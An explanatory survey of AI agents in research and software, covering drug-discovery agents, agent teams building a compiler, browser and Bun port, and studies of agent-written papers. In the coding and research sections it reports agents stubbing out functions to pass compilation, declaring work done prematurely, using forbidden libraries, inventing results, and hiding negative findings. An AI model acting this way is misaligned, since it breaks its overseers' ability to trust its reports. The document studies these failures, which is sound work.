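The overall accuracy of 79.4% slightly overstates how reliable Kosmos is for discovery, because discoveries usually depend on interpretations, and Kosmos did worst at those. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Links to sources help readers check numbers and citations, but they help much less with interpretations, because no single source contains them.

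Mitchener and colleagues also asked academic collaborators how long it would have taken them to reach the same findings, and the average answer was about six months. The team's own estimate, which allows 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, was about four months. Neither figure includes the time needed to find the wrong statements, which make up a fifth of the total.

### Seven claimed discoveries

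Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries and count four as new contributions to the literature. By their own classification, two of the four add support to findings people had already made, and a third is a new method of analysis. Only the fourth, about how neurons age, is a new finding of medical interest.

The other three repeat existing work, which makes them useful as tests. In one, Kosmos analyzed measurements from the brains of 17 mice, some of which researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It identified the same main change in metabolism as the researchers' then unpublished study, with almost identical figures. This shows that Kosmos can analyze data competently, but it doesn't independently confirm the biology, because anything odd about those 17 mice would have misled the researchers and Kosmos equally.

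Another Kosmos result repeated the findings of a study of nerve-cell connections that had been online since February 2025, so Kosmos could have read it. The team found no sign in the logs that it had. They also ran Kosmos again with models trained before the study appeared, and it reached both of the study's main findings. The rerun is stronger evidence than the log search alone because those models could not have learned the answer in training.

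The work on heart scarring is one of the two results that added support to existing findings. The researchers told Kosmos which statistical packages to use, and collaborators had analysed the same data by hand. Both analyses linked higher levels of a protein called SOD2 in the blood to less scarring. Each picked out 32 proteins, and 31 of them were the same. An earlier study had reported the correlation between SOD2 and scarring, and the new method gives some evidence that the link is causal.

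Kosmos also made mistakes. One of its analyses failed for technical reasons, and Kosmos switched to another method instead of fixing it. It then suggested that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small regulatory molecule attaches to the SOD2 gene's messenger RNA, but current databases list no predicted site there. The idea that SOD2 in the blood protects the heart may still be right. Mitchener and colleagues said in 2025 that laboratory tests were under way.

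### What a physical experiment adds

An experiment is a more independent check than a review by another agent, especially an agent running on the same model. A cell responds to a drug the same way however convincing the argument for the drug was.

This independence is limited because someone has to turn the cells' response into a number. For ripasudil, the number Finch calculated was more than four times the one people calculated. The check was most useful when people designed the measurement, ran it and repeated the analysis.

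People also influence the outcome through seemingly minor practical choices. Robin had suggested giving the retinal cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells to swallow, as they do in the eye. The researchers instead used fluorescent particles made from *E. coli* bacteria, because those were available. A drug that helps cells take in bacterial particles may not help them as much with the debris that matters in this disease.

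Experiments are also slow. After the retinal cells had filled the dish, the researchers left them to mature for seven days. The test itself took an hour with the drug and three hours with the particles. In seven days, one of the agents that Chen and colleagues used for alignment research could have run more than 300 half-hour training attempts in a row. Robin's preprint reports tests of 15 candidates in two rounds.

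With so few trials, the choice of candidates matters much more than in a fast computer search. Ranking hypotheses well could therefore be the most valuable thing these teams do, but it is also the part with the least evidence. Neither the leukaemia tests nor Robin's tests included lower-ranked drugs, so they can't show whether a high rank predicts success in the laboratory.

In a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine says the two *Nature* papers show laboratory research moving towards a cycle "with AI involved in every step". This description is accurate if "involved" includes outlining an experiment that people then adapt and carry out. A 2026 extension of Co-Scientist applies it to computational research, where agents can run the experiments themselves.

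### From a cell test to a treatment

Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, although the abstract of its 2025 preprint calls it "a novel treatment". Most of the tests used ARPE-19, a line of human retinal cells that laboratories have grown for decades and that behaves only partly like the tissue in an eye. The *Nature* version adds a test in primary cells, which are cells taken from human tissue (Ghareeb 2026, *Robin*). This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one cell line.

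Several questions remain before anyone could call ripasudil a treatment:

- Does the effect last? The cells had a few hours with the drug, while the disease develops over years.
- Can enough of the drug reach the back of the eye? Glaucoma drops act mainly at the front.
- Does more swallowing slow the loss of sight? It could be a result of the disease and not a cause.
- Is the drug safe for older patients who would use it for years?

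Animal studies can help with the first two. The last two need clinical trials, which have to follow patients for a year or more to see a difference because dry macular degeneration progresses slowly. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, often because they don't work in patients after working in cells and animals. Ripasudil's record in glaucoma could shorten the early safety work, but it isn't evidence that the drug preserves sight in this disease.

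*AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that systems like Robin could reshape early-stage drug discovery if governments support the necessary data and infrastructure. Early-stage discovery does not include clinical trials. If those take as long as before, patients will wait almost as long for a new treatment, even if agents find candidates ten times faster. The wait could shorten more if the agents' candidates also fail less often, but nobody can measure their failure rate until a good number of them have been through trials.

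## Software built by teams of coding agents

A computer can run thousands of tests on a program in minutes, so coding agents learn much sooner than drug researchers whether an idea works. In 2026, teams of agents wrote a compiler and a web browser, and translated a large program into another programming language.

### How many agents share one body of code

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, which stores the files and records every change, most often using software called Git. Each agent edits its own copy of the files and sends back a commit, which is a recorded set of changes. Git automatically combines edits to different files, but if two agents have edited the same lines, there is a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the lines should be.

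Separate copies keep agents from disturbing one another's half-finished work, but two agents can still do the same job. A team therefore needs a task list and a way to claim tasks. Agents often do this with a lock, a mark showing that others should leave a task or file alone until its owner has finished.

A merge without conflicts can still break the program. If one agent renames a function while another adds code that uses the old name, Git reports no conflict, but the program no longer compiles. Many projects therefore run their tests automatically on every change, a practice called continuous integration, and reject changes that fail.

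### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in February 2026.

The team had no orchestrator. Each agent picked what looked like the next most obvious problem and claimed it by adding a text file to the repository. If two agents claimed the same problem, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent back its work and deleted the text file. A new session with an empty context then took over.

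This worked while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from, but it stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, whose files all have to work together. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. A new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the test could move some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the candidates each time finds it in about ten builds. Each agent could now work on a different bug in different files.

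The finished compiler can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but it has serious gaps. It relies on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still faulty, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fully fix this.

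The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is warranted. Carlini says he wrote no compiler code, but he put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He watched for the agents' mistakes, wrote new tests to catch them, and added continuous integration when the agents began breaking finished work. According to Willison, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

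### Why Cursor's agents got stuck as equals

In January 2026, the code editor company Cursor tried a larger project, in which hundreds of agents set out to build a web browser from scratch (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

At first all the agents had equal status. They coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before claiming a task. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have. Waiting for the lock can cause this. If a task takes ten minutes and the agent holds the lock for four of them, the team can finish at most one task every four minutes, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. That is the output of 2.5 agents, however many the team has. The agents also forgot to release locks or edited the file without locking it.

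Lin then removed the locks and let an agent write to the file only if it had not changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

Carlini's agents were also equals and used locks, but each task had its own lock, so claiming one task never held up another. The test suites also gave the team a long list of small, independent problems, whereas Lin says the right way to divide the work on the browser was not obvious at the start. When Carlini's agents reached the kernel, they no longer had such a list, and they got stuck too.

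Lin's solution, described in *Towards self-driving codebases*, was to separate planning from coding, though it took several attempts. One version had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. That agent stopped launching workers, did the work itself and declared the job finished too early.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a sub-planner, which can do the same. A worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository, and sends its planner a report that includes any concerns or departures from the plan. Workers do not communicate with each other. Every part of the project now has an agent responsible for it, and workers no longer have to negotiate.

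Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because it had become a bottleneck. He stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the team while many agents rushed to fix it. The final system tolerates a small, steady number of errors and needs a clean-up before any release.

### Whether the browser works

The browser team ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Fortune (2026) took the experiment as a hint that AI will soon take on entire projects, as both Cursor and OpenAI have predicted.

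But Lin never meant outsiders to use the browser, and he later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software". His posts don't include a score on a web standards test suite, so the number of lines shows how active the agents were, not how well the browser works. The browser's size is also unclear. Cognition, whose product competes with Cursor's, counts the project among a wave of "sensational demos" and puts it at 200,000 lines. This lower figure may leave out code that agents wrote and later replaced.

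Lin says the system needed no intervention once the week-long run had started, but people had done a good deal of work before that. An early version settled on an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on his team's specification. The agents also used outside software libraries, although their instructions called for a browser built from scratch. For a later run, the team listed the forbidden libraries.

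### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun kept having memory faults, many of them caused by code that a compiler for the language Rust would have rejected. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the language Zig to Rust.

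He directed the agents through about 50 workflows, scripts that start agents and pass work among them. The main stages were:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the result down as a guide. Other agents then recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
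3. About 64 agents translated the rest, in four copies of the repository. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two reviewers looked for faults, and a fourth agent applied the corrections.
4. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by package.
5. They fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six versions of Bun for different computers.

The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught bugs in code that the compiler had accepted, such as memory that Bun would have freed twice.

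Sumner had to step in several times. In the first attempt at the full translation, agents sharing one folder used Git commands that hid or erased one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. In each case he changed the instructions and had the agents correct the code.

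Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. Each run makes over a million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, without removing or skipping a test, and has since found and fixed 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but not in the new). One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in both languages and performs an operation inside a check. Zig always performs the operation, but Rust skips both the check and the operation in the released version, so the fault appeared only outside the test builds.

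| | C compiler | Browser | Bun port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds; about 2,000 at the peak | About 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens; no price published | About $165,000 |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Main check | Compiler test suites and GCC | No published score | Bun's existing test suite |
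| State of the product | Builds many programs; inefficient output | Proof of concept | In everyday use |

Bun has the strongest evidence that the product works. Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the Claude Code program on his own computer. Sumner reports that the Rust version is 2% to 5% faster in most tests and that a severe memory leak is gone.

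A single agent working at the same pace would have needed up to seven months for the compiler and nearly two years for Bun, so the teams must have saved a lot of time. It is less clear whether they also produced better code. Lin's first attempt used a single agent, which lost track of the browser and kept reporting success, but that agent ran on an older model with far less computing. Wu and colleagues gave a single agent the same budget as a team for their small web applications, but none of the three builders did.

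### Tests the agents cannot see

Agents that write their own tests can make a program look more complete than it is. kiankyars (2026), a programmer, had Claude, Codex and Gemini build a database engine modelled on SQLite, a widely used database. The engine passed all 282 tests the agents wrote. It passed only 64 of more than 1,000 queries from an outside test suite, mostly because it lacked parts of the query language.

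Cursor later gave the same job to a much larger team of agents and hid the outside test suite from them. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin says the agents got SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. He compared the system that built the browser with a redesigned one, giving each the same models and four hours.

After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. All four versions of the new system eventually reached 100%. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced about 70 times as many commits as the new one in its first two hours, but most were wasted. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Lin's team paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

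The old system had built three separate packages for the query language because planners working apart had each designed their own. Yan's two sub-agents, which made a mismatched bird and background, had the same problem. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. The Cursor team changed many things at once, so the comparison does not show which change helped. The team had also already seen the old system do poorly on this task, so the comparison does not show how well the new design would do on other tasks.

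A perfect score also shows only that the suite's queries return the right answers, not that data would survive a power failure. One version passed every test with 4,645 lines of engine code, or fewer than six lines per page of the manual, so either the code is remarkably compact or the suite leaves much of the manual untested. Lin's team published one version and had only glanced at its code.

The cost depended heavily on the models, ranging from $1,339 with a strong planner and cheap workers to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports another run, with Fable 5 in both roles, that cost $20,057, though Lin graded it only informally.

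### Processors designed by agents

Engineers describe a processor in a programming language for hardware, and software turns that description into a layout for manufacturing, so agents can design a processor much as they write a program. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a system from their company, Verkor, that produced a finished layout from a 219-word specification in 12 hours.

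The system drafted a design, had sub-agents review it, and tested each part separately. It then ran programs on a simulation of the whole processor and compared the results with those of Spike, a reference simulator for RISC-V, the instruction set the processor had to implement. In one run, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agent traced the fault to a jump, after which the processor executed instructions it should have skipped.

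The design runs at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and its benchmark score is close to that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011. These figures come from design software, since nobody had made the chip. People had chosen the processor's basic structure in the specification. When Krishna and colleagues left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much worse processor. They still consider experienced human designers essential. In one case the system relied on the false assumption that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster.

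Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley started from a working design instead. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, they had agents improve BOOM, an open processor core that researchers had developed for more than a decade. Some agents each study one of 11 parts of the core, such as the cache, and propose a change. Others write the change, fix bugs and shorten the slowest paths in the circuit. A merge agent combines good designs from separate lines of development. The agents cannot see or alter the program that evaluates their work.

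In under a month, the agents produced a core that does 85% more work per clock cycle and runs at a 27% higher clock speed, making it about 2.3 times as fast (1.85 × 1.27) on a standard set of programs. It takes up 33% more area. The clock speed and area are estimates for an old manufacturing process, because the agents could not access confidential data about modern ones.

Cui and colleagues spent many months designing the procedure before that run. Their first version assigned agents to the core's worst bottlenecks, which hardly changed from one round to the next, so the agents neglected everything else. The researchers then had the agents work on all 11 parts in turn. A person had a more direct role in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), proposing directions, approving the work and deciding when to stop. The agents tested that processor on a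 reconfigurable chip, so some of the paper's results come from physical hardware.

### Rebuilding and inventing

A new product does something no earlier product did, even if its makers used familiar methods. A rebuilt product does what an existing one does, though it may run faster or be cheaper to make. An invention is a method that nobody knew before.

The compiler, the browser, the database and Verkor's processor are all rebuilds of existing kinds of product. Bun is an existing product rewritten in a different language, and BOOM is an existing processor core that now runs faster. The new version of BOOM could contain an invention, but Cui and colleagues present it as a better core rather than a new technique. Some of the algorithms found by propose-and-score searches are easier to call inventions, because nobody had them before.

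Rebuilding existing software suits a team of agents unusually well because the specification divides into parts and the agents can check the existing product when they are unsure of the right answer. The models have probably also learned from the original software during training. Carlini cut off his agents' internet access, but GCC's source code has been public for decades.

The short running times also exclude years of earlier human work. The Bun agents had a complete program to translate, an architecture to keep and a test suite that Sumner's team had been building since 2021. Carlini's agents relied on test suites that compiler developers had written for their own use. For a new product, somebody would first have to decide what it should do and how to check that it does. Lin expects that the scarce part of software engineering from now on will be the right description of what people want.

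Even when agents rebuild existing software, they can complete projects that a team would not otherwise have taken on. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements, and says his team would never have done it without the agents. He expects they would have kept fixing the same kinds of memory fault one at a time.

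## Writing a whole paper on a question set by people

An agent writing a research paper usually can't compare its work with an original, as agents that rebuild a program can, or measure it with a score, as agents that search for circle packings can. It has to decide for itself which experiments would answer the question and whether the answer is worth publishing.

### The AI Scientist, from idea to manuscript

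The 2024 version of The AI Scientist changed a human-written code template step by step, with each experiment building on the last. This often led to short-sighted research, according to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*. Their second version starts from a broad topic instead:

1. A language model writes research proposals, each with a hypothesis and a list of experiments. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, to see whether anyone has done the work already.
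2. A manager agent takes a proposal through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that leave out one component to see whether it matters).
3. The system drafts the paper in one pass, and a reasoning model then revises it.
4. A model that can read images compares the figures with their captions and the text.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of experiments. Each node holds a program, its results and its plots. If the program crashes, or the image model flags a plot as misleading, the system marks the node as faulty. It then picks several nodes to develop in parallel, trying to repair some faulty ones and improve the most promising working ones. The best node becomes the starting point for the next stage, and the system repeats that node's experiment with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary.

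This resembles the propose-and-score loop, except that a language model decides which node is best by looking at the measurements, training curves and plots. The model's judgement is a weak point. Luo and colleagues' audit, which found invented data in some runs, also found that the system tended to choose experiments by their test scores.

### One acceptance out of three

In 2025 Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for negative and unexpected results and received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the reviewers rejected the other two. The researchers withdrew the successful paper before publication, as they had agreed with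 the organisers.

People did much of the selecting. The system produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the researchers asked for practical applications. The researchers picked three ideas, ran each one several times and submitted the best manuscript for each without editing it. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one paper that passes review, not how often it does so. They don't say how many manuscripts they discarded.

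They estimate that workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of submissions, while the main conferences accept 20% to 30%. A typical workshop would therefore accept about two of three ordinary submissions. One acceptance out of three is a little worse, even after the selection, but three papers are too few to show a real difference.

The successful paper is about a neural network that learns to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The system added a penalty for large changes from one step to the next, which was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not help, and sometimes it made the results worse. The original proposal had included machine translation and a comparison with rival methods, but the finished paper tested only artificial arithmetic problems, and the reviewers asked for a wider range of tests.

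Yamada and colleagues found more serious problems when they examined the paper and its code. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, and one figure contradicted the text. They also warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory), when it applied to the representations of its inputs. They published two of the reviews. One reviewer made this mistake, gave the paper a 7 and reported high confidence. The other thought it quite likely that they had misunderstood central parts of the paper. Neither reviewer mentioned the data overlap.

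The same eight researchers later published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* in *Nature*, and *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites that paper. The second version has become a standard baseline, which the developers of Station, the subject of the next chapter, also use.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required an AI to be the main author of every paper. It received 315 submissions. The organisers removed 62 that were incomplete and had three language models review the other 253. Human experts then reviewed the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers accepted 48 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

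The human co-authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues suggest that people tended to be more involved in the better work.

They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The 14.9% represents only about seven papers. If these papers had been accepted at the same rate as the others, about eleven would have been accepted, so chance could explain the gap. The share of papers in which AI did more than half the work at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%). All these figures rely on the co-authors' self-reports.

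The language models disagreed a lot as reviewers. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. On papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.73 points, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that it left out experiments or reported only positive results.

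The organisers also searched the web for every cited work. They found nothing suspicious in 111 of the 253 papers. Each of the others had at least one reference that they could not match, which an AI may have invented.

The conference offers little evidence about teams of agents. Only about one in six accepted papers used a specialised research agent, and most researchers used ordinary commercial models.

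### Why acceptance is a weak test of novelty

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The two committees reached different decisions on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down around half of the accepted papers, according to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

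This randomness favours anyone who can easily write many papers. If each submission has a 20% chance of acceptance, ten independent submissions have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance, and a developer does not have to report the rejections. People may also have improved the accepted paper. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading meeting on language technology, but people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

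Novelty is especially hard for an ordinary reviewer to judge, because the reviewer must know the earlier work. A reviewer with a few hours may not recognise an old method under a new name. In one of the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewer had spent months on the same question as the agent. He pointed out that the agent's method was either identical to one published method or part of another, depending on how he read the unclear description. A less specialised reviewer could easily have missed this.

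### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their tests shadow evaluations. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote that paper grade the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agent therefore cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers know the question well.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" question was whether one can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the correct answers, goes off when new data make such a model less accurate but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

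For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate computing credits, and open access to the web. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents. People repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but they gave no advice on the research.

The agents did all of the engineering, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but the papers were poor.

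| | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | Just over a third | About 40% |

### From good ideas to weak papers

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and when an idea failed, they replaced it with a less ambitious one. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". That agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

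The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had more than four days left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal signals offer no advantage for this kind of alarm. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts cannot show that no such signal exists. A researcher with that much time and money could have looked for a better idea or at least tested the old ones properly.

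Each agent had a reviewing sub-agent that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex. This time the agents spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. They found a real dataset to work with but again made no new contribution. So the unspent money in the first two runs probably reflected poor planning in general rather than a tendency to underspend.

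The agents worked as teams, and in the OpenClaw runs a main agent directed the sub-agents. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case. But the agents rarely used sub-agents to start fresh, even though a new sub-agent would have begun with no knowledge of the failed approaches. Kirgis and colleagues did not test one agent working alone with the same budget, so it is unclear whether the teams helped.

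### What two cases can show

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and both questions came from one field and called for original methods. The records are more useful for showing how the agents failed, because similar mistakes appeared across two questions and two models. Similar agents might do better on a question that needs less creativity. Members of the same group had earlier used a similar setup to build and release an iPhone app without human help.

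Using the original researchers as reviewers also risks bias, because they had already chosen their own way to answer the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. In a side note to his review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which may reflect such bias. But his main objections would count against any paper on the subject. The agent had picked its traits by hand, measured them partly by counting typical words, and included no graphs of its results. The AI reviewers, which had not seen the original papers, found many of the same faults.

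The test also required a paper, so agents could not just report that they had failed. This may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and records so that others can check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed records for the question whose original paper was still private. Stronger models have come out since, and the group plans to test some of them.

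### A diagnosis of 800 runs

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined many more cases in less depth, using 100 tasks from published research in seven fields. In 30 of them, the agent had to improve a score. In the other 70, it was given what scientists had known and what remained unexplained, but not what the paper had found. Eight combinations of a model and agent software each attempted every task without human help.

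Another AI agent then searched the code, records and reports of all 800 runs for 45 types of failure. On 50 runs that people had also labelled, it agreed with them on 92% of the labels but missed about a fifth of the failures. It recorded 12,712 failures in total, or about 16 per run. These were among the most common:

| Failure | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent finds a serious flaw in its work but reports the same conclusion | 82.5% |
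| The report overstates the results and hides negative ones | 78.1% |
| The method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The report describes a method that the code does not carry out | 72.1% |

Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the failures, partly because only seven of the 45 types on the list of failures concern engineering. The 82.5% figure is also less certain than it looks, because it belongs to a group of failures that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in those labels.

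One agent had to solve six problems, and its score was the average over all six. On one problem it scored −12.1, far behind the existing method, and it identified this in its notes as its main weakness. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent went back to a problem where it was already ahead and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average from −2.03 to −1.96. Matching the existing method on the problem where it scored −12.1 would have brought the average to about zero.

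The same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and agent software, so Fei and colleagues conclude that the models lack the habit of checking their own work and changing course. But each model ran with only one kind of agent software, and six of the eight used Claude Code, so the comparison cannot separate the models' weaknesses from the software's. Fei and colleagues did not test whether an orchestrator could make up for either.

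### Where the two studies agree and differ

In both studies, the agents could usually do the engineering, and they often recognised a problem without solving it. The studies' findings differ most on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. If anything, the agents were too willing to give up an attractive claim. Fei and colleagues found that agents hid negative results in more than three-quarters of runs, and this was among the ten most common failures for every model, including Opus 4.8.

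The difference may come from the setup, since both studies included Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its sub-agents and gave it several reviewers and nearly a week. Fei and colleagues' runs averaged 92 steps, and the agent's check of its own report was the only required review. The two groups also used different definitions, and Fei and colleagues counted milder forms of overstatement.

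Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. In the shadow evaluations, agents facing repeated rejection mostly changed the claim, since that takes much less work than finding a better result. So such a rule might make papers more honest, but it probably wouldn't make them more original.

### Newer systems

Developers of newer systems make stronger claims. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that their agents write publishable papers with higher average ratings than papers by people. But the ratings come from AI reviewers, and at Agents4Science the choice of reviewer alone could change the average score by almost two points on a six-point scale.

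Sakana AI's successor to the second AI Scientist can work with people or alone. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted a paper that researchers had written with a development version of the system. In one of the separate, fully autonomous runs, the system developed a search method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a well-known method, on five of seven simulated control tasks. This result is useful, but the problem had a score, and agents were already strong on problems of that kind.

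The extended version of Co-Scientist also covers the whole path from an idea to a paper. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of it in three fields. According to a summary by the Japanese site TechFeed, people led the work in materials science and shared it with the system in biology, while the system worked fully autonomously in computer science. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had also done computational research on their own, so autonomy alone would not be an advance on the shadow evaluations. It matters more whether specialists who know the problem would accept the result.

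Co-Scientist worked with a semi-automated reactor to look for a safer way of making MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials usually made by hazardous etching. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the experiments produced a layered material similar to the target, but researchers had not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

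## Agents that choose their own questions

Agents that choose their own questions can't rely on people to decide what is worth answering. They have to judge this themselves, before they know what they will find. In two experiments in the second half of 2026, agents had some freedom to choose. Teams of six agents in Station chose their own lines of research within a broad question, and 936 agents on the research platform alphaXiv chose their own hypotheses within broad themes.

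### Judging worth without a score

A result can be complete and correct without being worth much. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, give the example of a circuit, a part of a language model that does one job. Researchers could list every weight and computation in it, but they would value a good explanation of how it works far more. No program can score that difference, so agents must rely on their own judgement, which may not match that of people in the field.

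Agents may also pick a question because it is easy and then argue that it is important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Suppose an agent has time for either six small variations on a known test, each with an 80% chance of a clear result, or one hard question with a 20% chance. The small studies produce 4.8 results on average and the hard question 0.2, so the hard question is the better choice only if its answer is worth more than 24 times as much as a small result. A specialist may well think it is, but an agent that goes by the number of finished results will always choose the small studies.

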